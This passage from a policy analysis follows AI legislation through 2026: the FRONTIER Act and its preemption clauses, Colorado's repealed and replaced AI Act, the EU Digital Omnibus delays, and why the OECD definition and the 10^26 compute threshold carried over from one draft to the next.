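In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, a text released for comment but not formally introduced. Unlike the moratorium, it offered federal rules in return for preempting state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety framework, and that violations could cost up to $1 million a day. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, adds that these developers would also need outside audits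 and continuing assessment by federally licensed organisations.

In exchange, the draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan's office argued that the expiry date would force Congress to return to the subject. The expiry date would also have restored the states' powers if Congress failed to act again, whereas a permanent ban would have favored companies. The sponsors nevertheless wrote in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a Bloomberg Government article for the draft's release, that the framework itself had to be durable enough to survive changes in Congress.

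The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had already bought advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws. Its president, Brad Carson, said the draft turned the floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling.

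Bullock (2026), who supports federal rules, made a more detailed criticism in *Congress Should Do Something*. He called the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI but judged it harmful overall as written, because of the scope of its preemption. His main concern was the phrase "specifically regulating", which no existing federal preemption law uses, so nobody can be sure how courts would read it. He expected them to look at what a state law does in practice, regardless of its label. In an earlier case, *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law regulates.

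Under the draft, a court might block a state law requiring companies to prevent the chatbots they operate from having sexual conversations with children. Although the law is aimed at operators, the court could decide that it regulates development if retraining the model were the only reliable way to comply. The draft would therefore have made some child safety laws uncertain while offering no federal child safety rules. Bullock also worried that the ban would block laws states had yet to write. It would have covered 2027 to 2029, when he expected AI's risks to grow and states to pass laws that were politically unrealistic in 2026.

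### The FRONTIER Act

After seven weeks of comments, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. They had taken its frontier safety rules from a 269-page draft that also covered schools, research and labour data. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), the bill would preempt much less state law than the draft. States could not impose new requirements on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting, but could still regulate child safety, privacy, consumer protection and how people use AI.

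The table compares how three proposals would probably have treated different state laws.

| State law | Cruz–Blackburn compromise, 2025 | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks for frontier models, as in SB 53 | Blocked, with no replacement | Replaced by federal rules | Replaced by federal rules |
| Public summaries of training data, as in California's AB 2013 | Blocked | Blocked | Kept |
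| Child safety rules for chatbots | Exempt, though opponents doubted it | Unclear | Kept |
| General civil rights and product liability law | Mostly kept | Kept | Kept |

The narrower wording is clearly a better fit, because it removes roughly those state laws for which the bill provides a federal substitute. Its scope is still somewhat unclear, since the summary refers to "new" state obligations but also describes the clause as aimed at existing laws, including SB 53. The summary also mentions no expiry date, so the sponsors may have dropped the three-year limit when they narrowed the ban.

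The sponsors also changed which developers the law would cover. Like SB 53's, the June draft's revenue test missed laboratories with large budgets but few sales. The FRONTIER Act's main tier starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending on AI development, measured over three years. A laboratory with $60 million in revenue and $3 billion in spending would now have to publish a framework and hire an auditor. A laboratory with the same spending but no revenue would still have only the basic duties.

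Other changes narrowed the bill. The June draft required every large developer to hire a licensed organisation to judge whether its safety measures were adequate. The July bill requires this only of companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending. It also lets officials raise the thresholds for coverage, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. Congress would have to pass another law to cover dangerous models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The new bill's nine sections also omit a whistleblower protection that Bullock had criticised as too weak.

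The bill defines a reportable incident more broadly than SB 53 does. According to the sponsors' summary, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts even if nobody is injured. This definition would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which SB 53 did not. Erin Houchin, one of the sponsors, cited the attack when she introduced the bill, but OpenAI had admitted responsibility only two days earlier, so the attack is unlikely to have prompted the wording.

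LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and the page listed no further action as of September. Senators were meanwhile negotiating their own bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a duty of care for developers, a federal power to block the release of unsafe models and another override of state laws. They had published no text by mid-September.

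The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Democrats will take over both chambers that day, according to Hendrix and Jackson (2026) in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. The next version of the bill will probably place stricter requirements on companies. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate Democrats, wants mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the risks they create, according to Giella (2026) in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* that Senate Democrats were still debating how to proceed and that one senator had proposed a special committee.

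### Did failure teach the drafters anything?

The preemption drafters learned the most. The defeats of 2025 explain part of the change in their approach, and an advance in AI explains another part. After the 99–1 defeat, a moratorium that offered nothing in return had little future. Obernolte, who had supported the moratorium, spent months trying to find a Democratic partner. Bullock reports that Trahan finally agreed to join him because of Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose hacking skills alarmed officials in April 2026.

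The proposal improved between June and July without first being defeated. Representative Scott Peters said that he had supported the first draft so that its sponsors could develop a better bill, and that "that process worked", in Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Sponsors usually praise their own bills, so the reaction of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, is better evidence. Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* reports that the group opposed the June draft because the preemption went too far, and backed the July bill. By publishing a draft before introducing a bill, the sponsors learned what their critics wanted in seven weeks, while the moratorium's sponsors had to lose a vote to learn much the same thing.

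The self-driving bills are the opposite case. Their sponsors have known since 2018 that some senators wanted limits on arbitration, which would take only a few lines to draft. They chose to leave the limits out because the companies the bills were meant to help did not want them. The new requirement for a safety case makes the bills more workable, but it probably owes more to engineering practice than to the bills' failure, since an industry standard for such cases appeared in 2020.

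Wyden, Booker and Clarke rewrote their definition without a vote or markup to learn from. They described the 2022 changes as technical improvements that clarified which algorithms and companies the bill covered. Outside experts could give them that kind of advice. A hearing would have added objections from companies and opposing members, and the lack of one may be why the text has hardly changed since.

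The officials who drafted the 2023 amendments to Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) learned to name the covered uses in the statute, while the next government concluded that it should regulate less. The evidence for the government's conclusion is weak, because AIDA lapsed before the committee had voted on it, held up by a dispute over a different part of the same bill. A better lesson might have been to put the two subjects in separate bills.

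### Other reasons to bring a bill back

Some sponsors don't expect their bill to pass. Within a week of Trump's order against state AI laws, Senator Ed Markey introduced the States' Right to Regulate AI Act, which would have barred the administration from spending federal money to carry out the order. Axios' *Senate Dems fight back on Trump's AI order* (2025) treated the bill as an early sign of Democratic resistance. To become law, it would have needed Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. The bill was an easy way to signal opposition, and it committed its supporters to a position before any negotiation began.

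Other bills have yet to win a majority. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which would stop large platforms from favouring their own products, dates from 2021. Van Hollen's plan for 2027 lists it among the bills that deserve full consideration by the Senate. Clarke, the House sponsor of the Algorithmic Accountability Act, is also promoting an Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act with Markey. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists that bill as introduced. Sponsors with several related bills ready can use whichever one suits the circumstances.

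A failed bill can also supply wording for later legislation. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019 covered a computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making". The bipartisan American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 used almost the same phrase to define the algorithms that large companies would have to assess. That bill also lapsed, after a House committee had approved it 53–2. The definition in New York City's 2021 law on hiring software also begins with a computational process derived from machine learning or statistics. The similar wording suggests borrowing but does not prove it, since many drafters were using such terms by then.

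Federal bills can also take text from state laws. Bullock found that parts of the June 2026 federal draft came almost word for word from SB 53, California's rewritten law, which the draft would override.

Most successful federal AI legislation since late 2022 has passed as part of the annual defence bill, according to Kraus (2026) in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. Sponsors therefore have a reason to keep a finished text ready every year. This route also favours provisions that few members oppose, unlike the moratorium or a national rule for self-driving cars.

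### What filled the gap

While Congress debated self-driving cars, states wrote their own rules. California, for example, requires companies to get permits before testing or deploying driverless vehicles. Since 2021, NHTSA has used its existing powers to require companies to report crashes involving automated driving. By July 2026, the Trump administration was developing rules on how self-driving vehicles should behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). It had also proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for cars with higher levels of automation, as Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reported. A car that complies with the revised standard doesn't need an exemption from it, so the change could make the nine-year argument about exemption caps much less important.

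A patchwork of rules covers automated decisions. New York City requires employers to have some hiring software audited for bias each year, and Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. In place of a federal law, Canada has relied mostly on voluntary or provincial measures. Companies began signing a federal code of conduct for generative AI in September 2023. Quebec already gave people the right to know when a company had made a decision about them entirely by machine, and Ontario passed a law on the public sector's use of AI in 2024. A person who applies for the same job in two provinces can therefore have different rights in each.

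The states did the most on frontier AI. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than the year before, despite the president's order, and that many were bringing back narrower versions of measures that governors had vetoed. Illinois added an independent audit requirement to the model that California and New York had set. By June, the White House had given no sign that it had sued a state or withheld money.

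Federal officials also improvised. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Claude Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from public use. Bullock took no firm view on whether the decision was justified, but objected that the government had used powers designed for other purposes and had given the company no due process. The FRONTIER Act would instead let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding, and the company could challenge it in court. Federal officials could not restrict a model on those grounds in any other way.

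Each year without a federal law also makes preemption harder to negotiate. In July 2025, no state had a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models for the moratorium to override. A year later, California, New York and Illinois did, and each had officials and legislators with a reason to defend its own version.

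## What happens when a law is passed first and repaired later?

In the spring of 2024, when the Algorithmic Accountability Act had not yet had its first markup in Congress, Colorado's legislature passed a law on the same subject. The legislature left almost two years to correct the text before companies had to comply. The EU similarly set the AI Act's high-risk duties to start at least two years after the Act became law. By the end of July 2026, Colorado had repealed its law and the EU had postponed its high-risk duties, and neither set of rules had yet applied to any company.

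### Signed with reservations

Senate Bill 24-205, known as the Colorado AI Act, was meant to stop companies from discriminating through software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May 2024, though some people at the Capitol had expected a veto, according to The Colorado Sun (2024). He had told reporters that the February 2026 start date left "ample time" for improvements, and he sent legislators a letter about his reservations. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reports that he asked industry and others to "fine tune the provisions" before the law took effect.

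The Colorado Technology Association called the process rushed and thought the law's definition of AI could describe all software. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology thought the enforcement provisions were weak and the exemption for small businesses too wide. The law's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, said that a Connecticut bill had influenced it. That bill failed the same year, reportedly after a veto threat.

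Less than four weeks after the signing, Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser promised in a letter to revise the law (State of Colorado, 2024). They wanted to narrow the definition of AI, shift the duties from small firms that use the software to the companies that develop it, and replace advance disclosure with investigations after the fact. People who received an unfavorable decision would appeal to the attorney general instead of the company.

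Agreeing on the details took much longer. In its *Report and Recommendations* (2025), the Colorado Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force, made up of legislators, companies and consumer advocates, sorted the proposed changes by how much support they had. Members agreed on a few minor points but firmly disagreed about the duty of care and the term "substantial factor", which largely determined what the law covered.

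Attempts to amend the law failed in the 2025 session, so Polis called a special session for August, partly to try again. According to Government Technology, legislators changed only the start date, from 1 February to 30 June 2026. A week before, TechFreedom's *Please Pause and Improve Colorado’s AI Law (SB 24-205)* (2025) had recommended a pause and targeted improvements.

A new working group then settled on a framework that dropped the audit requirements and kept notices to consumers. Polis endorsed it on 17 March 2026 and said the group had been unanimous (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Law to Target Transparency Under Gov. Polis Rewrite*, 2026). In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to overturn the 2024 law. The US Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April, the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law. Three days later, a judge froze enforcement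 at the parties' joint request (LawFuel, 2026). The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, dates from 1 May and passed on 12 May (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Polis signed it on 14 May, nearly two years after signing the original.

### What Colorado kept and dropped

The table compares the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) with its *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). Both use "deployer" for a company that uses a system to make decisions about people.

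| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs | Any technology that processes personal data and computes an output used in a decision about someone |
| Link to the decision | Output assists the decision and could alter the outcome | Output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome |
| Kinds of decision | Eight, including legal services | Seven, without legal services |
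| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers must use reasonable care | Existing anti-discrimination law only |
| Testing | Deployers run a risk programme and assess each system's impact every year | No duty |
| Reports to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | No duty |
| Notice before a decision | Sent directly to the person where possible | Prominent public notice is enough |
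| After an unfavourable decision | Main reasons, correction of data, appeal with human review if technically feasible | Account of the system's role within 30 days, correction of data, human review if commercially reasonable |
| Chance to fix a violation | Defence for companies that find and fix their own violations and follow a recognised risk framework | Usually 60 days after a warning, until 2030 |

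The new law is narrower in most respects, but it defines the technology more broadly. The examples below show the effect. One is the loan program from the discussion of the EU's definition of AI, in the version where a loan officer chose the points by hand.

| System | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning program that picks which 20 of 200 CVs a recruiter reads | Covered | Covered |
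| Loan scorer with points that a loan officer chose | Doubtful | Covered |
| Chatbot that summarises CVs for a manager without scoring or recommending anyone | Covered if the manager relies on the summaries | Not covered |
| Machine-learning program that decides which clients a law firm accepts | Covered | Not covered |

Covering the loan scorer is an improvement, because the applicant gets the same score no matter who chose the points. Leaving out the chatbot is harder to defend, because a summary that omits an applicant's best qualification can lose her the job as easily as a low score can.

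The larger loss is the duty to look for discrimination. Suppose a hiring program rejects 60% of applicants over 50 and 30% of everyone else. Under the new law, each rejected applicant can learn that the employer used the program, correct her data and ask for a person to reconsider the decision. But she sees only her own case, and the employer no longer has to compare the two groups. She can still sue under anti-discrimination law if she suspects a pattern, but she would first need figures that nobody has to produce. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, objected that the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements.

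The June 2024 letter was a poor guide to the new law. Deployers still have most of the duties, and people still appeal to the company. The reviewer must have training and the power to overturn the decision, and must not simply default to the program's output. These requirements are more specific than anything in the 2024 text. The new law also voids contracts that make a developer or deployer pay for the other's discrimination.

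### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed its first changes to the AI Act on 19 November 2025, as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital rules. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) says the law aims to reduce the burden on companies and address acknowledged problems in implementing the Act.

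It mainly postpones the high-risk duties. For systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, the start date moves from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI that is part of a product under EU safety law, such as a machine or a toy, it moves from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The general transparency duties still began in August 2026, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The "Digital Omnibus" on AI* (2026).

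Legislators also added a ban that the Commission had not proposed. From 2 December 2026, the Act prohibits AI systems that create or manipulate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material (Abreu Advogados, 2026). Around the start of 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok had made large numbers of sexualised images of real people. Because the Omnibus had to pass before August, it gave the ban a quick route into law, much as large American bills do for the hitchhiker bills inserted into them.

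The remaining changes are smaller. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the Commission's AI Office and a wider legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, which should make it easier to find patterns like the one in the hiring example. Cooley (2026) also mentions clarifications of scope. The definition of an AI system hasn't changed, so banks still don't know whether a regression model counts, though they have 16 more months before the answer affects them.

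### Why the dates slipped

Late technical standards are the main reason for the EU's delay. The Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, and relies on European standards bodies to turn such phrases into tests companies can run. The Commission asked for the standards by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that deadline. In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the duties start once standards or other support were available, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. If standards are late again, the duties will start without them unless legislators postpone a second time.

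A lack of standards doesn't explain Colorado's delay, because the 2024 law accepted existing risk frameworks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the International Organization for Standardization. Companies could follow these from the day Polis signed it.

Regulators were unready in both the EU and Colorado. EU countries had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the Act, and many were late. Colorado's legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 and less than half a staff position to carry out the new law in the law's first budget year. The department published draft rules in August 2026, more than two years after the first signing. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the department asked the public to help choose between two competing tests of when the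 law covers an AI tool, the same question that had divided the task force.

The repair also repeated a fault of the original timetable, because the attorney general's deadline for adopting rules on notices and human review is 1 January 2027, the day companies have to start complying. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months after the final rules. The chamber usually wants more time, but companies can't design a process to follow rules that don't exist yet. The department had promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

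Companies lobbied hard for both delays. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The next day a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause, but less than five months later the Commission proposed one. This timing fits the lobbying explanation, but the standards were also falling further behind in those months, so it's unclear whether lobbying or the late standards mattered more.

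Colorado offers a better test, because three industry groups put their demands in writing, and Champoux (2024) presented them to the task force in *Proposals to Improve SB24-205*. The groups obtained a period for fixing violations, an end to mandatory self-reporting and new wording for the main terms that define the law's scope. They failed to replace the right of appeal with a right to report concerns to the attorney general. The outcome looks like a bargain in which industry won more than it lost.

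Federal pressure is also a plausible cause. xAI sued after the working group had agreed on its framework, so the suit may explain why the bill passed in under two weeks but not what was in it. President Trump's order against state AI laws, signed in December 2025, came early enough to affect the bargaining, and it gave consumer advocates a reason to accept a weaker law that might survive. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also links the repeal to wider worries about over-regulation, visible in the EU's agreement on a delay. The EU reached that agreement in May 2026, too late to influence the framework, though the Commission's proposal was already public.

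The 2024 text also had drafting faults. One exemption listed 18 technologies, including calculators, spreadsheets and spell-checkers, that did not count as high-risk unless they were a substantial factor in an important decision. But a system was high-risk only if it was a substantial factor in such a decision, so the exemption removed nothing from the law's scope. The 2026 law excludes most of these technologies outright. This gives the list some effect, but it also gives companies a reason to describe a tenant-screening product as a database.

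### Firms that prepared early

Postponing a law can penalise the companies that prepared for it early. Illinois Lawyer Now (2026) told readers who had been working to comply with Colorado's 2024 law that they were "preparing for the wrong thing". Reason Foundation cites an estimate of about $20,000 per company for the first year of complying with a similar California rule. A company that spent that much to meet Colorado's original deadline gained little over a competitor that did nothing.

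Companies may learn from this to wait. Suppose preparation costs $20,000. A company that prepares early wastes half of that if legislators replace the law, while a company that waits pays an extra $5,000 for a last-minute rush if the law starts on time. If *p* is the chance of replacement, preparing early is cheaper only when 10,000*p* is less than 5,000(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is below one in three. After two changes of date, many companies would estimate a higher chance and wait. Few will then be ready as the next deadline approaches, which becomes an argument for another delay.

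The objection is stronger against Colorado than against the EU. Colorado replaced the duties themselves, so the risk programmes and impact assessments that companies prepared no longer meet any requirement of the law, although they may still help a company avoid discrimination claims. The Omnibus left most high-risk duties unchanged. A European bank that has already documented its credit-scoring system can use the same file in December 2027, and has mainly lost its head start. Starting on time could also have been unfair, because companies might have had to redo their work when the standards arrived.

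### A faulty law and a failed bill

When a bill fails, most of the burden falls on its sponsors and the people it would have protected, whereas a faulty law spreads the burden to companies, their lawyers and the officials who have to write rules for it. Colorado's 2024 law also failed the people it was meant to protect, because it never took effect. They will have waited more than two and a half years between its signing and the start of the replacement's duties.

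The attack on Hugging Face exposed the gap in SB 53's incident rule within seven months of the law taking effect. Nobody ever had to comply with Colorado's 2024 law or the EU's high-risk duties, so their critics could judge them only from the text, as they would a bill. Colorado's technology association had raised its main objections by the day before Polis signed, so the faults were already known and the delay came from disagreement over how to fix them.

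Passing the law changed what would happen if the two sides failed to agree. When a bill is stuck, its opponents can wait, as opponents of the Algorithmic Accountability Act have since 2019. Once a law has a start date, companies that dislike it need a new law to avoid it, so they have a reason to negotiate. This probably helps explain why human review survived in Colorado although the governor had proposed moving appeals elsewhere. The pressure to negotiate weakened in August 2025, when legislators found it easier to agree on a new date than on new wording, and weakened further when the court froze enforcement.

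Extending a law already in force can also be faster than writing a new one. The Omnibus took just over eight months from proposal to law, while the AI Act took more than three years. To ban nudification apps, lawmakers only had to add them to a list of prohibitions that regulators already knew. Changing the Act's duties was harder. According to Mondaq (2026), negotiators had expected to agree in late April 2026 but disagreed over how the Act should apply to products covered by other safety laws. The Omnibus entered into force six days before the duties it postponed would have begun.

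Connecticut, where the 2024 bill that influenced Colorado's law failed, allows a rough comparison between the two routes. By 1 October 2026, a later Connecticut act had begun to impose duties on companies, as Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. Colorado's duties start three months later, and xAI's lawsuit could still delay them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Connecticut's earlier start doesn't mean that it solved Colorado's problem sooner, because the two acts differ in content. For example, one of Connecticut's first duties requires employers to disclose whether AI played a part in mass layoffs.

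## Why do some early wordings survive every redraft?

Passing a law doesn't always settle its wording. Colorado replaced most of its 2024 AI law before any company had to comply with it. But some wording survives even when a law is repealed and replaced. New York repealed its law on frontier models in March 2026, about three months after Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, and enacted a new one with different duties, smaller penalties and a different regulator, but the same compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

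A wording may survive because it is good, which seems to be true of the single-insurer model in Britain's vehicle law. Entrenchment is the better explanation when critics have identified a fault and a workable alternative exists, but legislators keep the old text because changing it would be too difficult. The difficulty can have several causes, and each leaves different evidence.

### How a wording becomes hard to change

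The simplest reason early wordings survive is copying. Drafters usually start from an existing text and edit the parts that somebody has complained about, so everything else stays, including faults that nobody noticed. The clearest evidence of copying is an accidental detail that appears in both the old and new texts, because drafters working independently would be unlikely to choose the same one.

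Software can find such overlaps. For *Text as Policy* (2018), Linder, Desmarais and colleagues searched about 500,000 state bills for shared passages, using an algorithm that molecular biologists developed to match genetic sequences. The algorithm adds points for each matching word, subtracts points for each mismatch or gap, and returns the pair of passages with the highest score. Two of the bills, from Alaska and North Carolina, proposed a "compact for a balanced budget". If a match earns two points and a mismatch or gap loses one, those five words score 10. Including the phrases just before them adds eight matches, two mismatches and a gap, which raises the score to 23.

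The eight extra matches are mostly standard legislative phrasing that bills on any subject share, so researchers have to discount such matches. The method can also miss ideas that a drafter copies in different words. Even a perfect match shows where a wording came from but not why later drafters kept it.

A clause can also survive because it is part of a bargain. If one side accepted a vague definition in return for a lower penalty, anyone who tries to fix the definition invites the other side to reopen the penalty. Negotiators may therefore leave a clause alone even when they agree it is faulty. Minutes or letters could show this. Without them, researchers can check whether unrelated clauses also change when somebody reopens the text.

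A complaint about unclear wording can reopen other parts of a deal, as happened with New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Hochul complained in her signing memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). City & State (2025) reported that she proposed a complete rewrite, and that talks with legislators apparently reached a stalemate before the two sides compromised. The final version cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, a change that did not make the bill's obligations more specific.

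Outside authorities can also protect a wording. Legislators who adopt a definition from an international body don't have to debate it themselves, and they can answer critics by pointing to the body's expertise. If they are deferring to that expertise, they will probably cite the body and update their text when it revises its definition. Legislators who keep using a version that the body has abandoned are probably just copying old text.

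A law's wording becomes expensive to change once companies and regulators have invested in it. Companies build compliance programmes around its terms, and regulators hire staff and design forms. A new wording then has to be enough of an improvement to justify the cost of switching. Strong evidence of this would be companies that opposed a wording before it took effect and defended it afterwards, or objections to the cost of a change rather than its merits.

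New York's officials have begun to invest in enforcing the RAISE Act. The state's financial regulator has opened registration for large developers, and the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The companies covered will also pay fees towards the regulator's costs, so narrowing the definition of a large developer would leave fewer companies to share those costs. But these investments came after the March 2026 rewrite, so they can't explain why the threshold survived it.

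Finally, the first framing of a subject often decides which committee or ministry handles it. That body sees the subject through its own expertise, and a new framing might move the subject to another body. One sign of this would be a subject that stays with the same agency after it has grown beyond the agency's expertise.

State laws on frontier AI first focused on catastrophic risks, and several give emergency agencies a role. In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services. In Illinois, audit reports go to the emergency management agency and the attorney general, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. New York's original text gave a similar role to its homeland security and emergency services division, but the 2026 rewrite moved oversight to the Department of Financial Services, which the National Law Review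 describes as an aggressive enforcer of cybersecurity rules. Oversight was evidently easy to reassign before any agency had started work.

### The OECD's definition of an AI system

The OECD began work on a definition in 2018. It chose to define an "AI system" rather than "AI" because a system is more tangible and therefore more useful in policy (OECD, 2024). Sun and colleagues found that most definitions in regulations and technical standards go back to this work or to the textbook behind it, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The textbook describes an agent that perceives its surroundings, reasons about them and acts, a structure the OECD's expert group adopted in 2019.

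The OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system covered machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". In November 2023 the OECD changed it to cover systems that infer how to generate outputs, added "content" to the list of outputs, and allowed objectives to be "explicit or implicit". The addition of "content" means a lawyer no longer has to argue that a picture from an image generator is a prediction or a decision. Including implicit objectives matters because a system can learn objectives from its training data that nobody wrote down.

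The table shows which version several texts used, and for what.

| Date | Text | Version of the wording | Term it defines |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | US National AI Initiative Act | 2019 | Artificial intelligence |
| 2023 | Risk framework of the US standards institute, NIST | 2019, combined with an international technical standard | AI system |
| 2024 | EU AI Act | 2023 | AI system |
| 2024 | Colorado's first AI law | 2023 | AI system |
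| June 2025 | RAISE Act as New York's legislature passed it | 2019 | Artificial intelligence |
| March 2026 | RAISE Act as amended | 2023 | Artificial intelligence model |

The OECD's authority probably influenced the wording in Europe. The OECD revised its definition with the AI Act in mind, and EU negotiators then moved their text towards the revision. NIST also states in its framework that it adapted its definition from the OECD's.

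New York looks more like a case of copying. Its legislators passed the 2019 wording 19 months after the OECD had replaced it, and one phrase suggests they took it from federal law. The OECD's expert group had described systems that turn what they perceive into models "manually or automatically". The federal statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, refers only to analysis "in an automated manner", and the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) uses the same phrase. Congress has never updated its definition, so anyone who copies from federal law still gets the version from before ChatGPT.

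The 2026 amendment brought in the newer wording, but probably by copying again, this time from California. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) defines an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers how to generate outputs. The OECD wrote most of those words to describe a whole AI system, of which a model is only one part. The difference can affect when developers must report, because they must publish a new report when they release a substantially modified version of a frontier model. Suppose a company gives an existing model access to a web browser and a long-term memory without changing its trained numbers. If "model" means those numbers, the model has not changed, but if it means a machine-based system, the company may have to publish a new report.

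Sun and colleagues argue that the OECD's 2022 framework made this confusion worse. For simplicity, the framework merged the model with the system's decision-making logic, which the 2019 group had named separately.

Other problems were there from the start. The 2019 group said that an AI system consists of sensors, decision-making logic and something that acts on the world. On a strict reading, a program that only calculates a credit score isn't an AI system because it can't approve a loan. The group's diagram allowed a person to do the acting, which makes the program count but also makes the bank employee who approves the loan part of the AI system.

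The OECD never intended its definition to settle such cases, and its memorandum explicitly leaves questions of liability to individual countries. Legislators who borrow the wording get its authority, but its writers did not design it for assigning legal duties.

### A number from a revoked order

The 10²⁶ threshold entered American policy in October 2023 through President Biden's executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). The order required companies to report to the government on models they trained with more computing than this. The figure was a stopgap until the Commerce Department defined the technical conditions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state and federal legislators kept using the number.

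| Text | Compute test | Other tests of scope | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, October 2023 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data | Revoked |
| SB 1047, August 2024 | Over 10²⁶ | Training cost over $100 million | Vetoed |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | Over 10²⁶ | Training cost over $100 million, or a smaller model distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Signed, then replaced |
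| SB 53, September 2025 | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue test for the main duties | In force |
| RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue test for the main duties | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue and spending tests | Pending in Congress |

The other tests changed repeatedly while the number stayed the same. The drafters also kept some of the order's language. New York's amended law covers models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", a phrase from the order. The 2025 version also took its definition of an AI model from the order, although Trump had revoked the order before Assembly Member Alex Bores introduced the bill that March.

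It's hard to see why anyone starting afresh in 2025 or 2026 would have chosen the same number, 10²⁶ operations. No known danger begins there, and the EU had chosen 10²⁵. Copying and the convenience of a figure that companies already knew explain the match better.

### How New York came to match California

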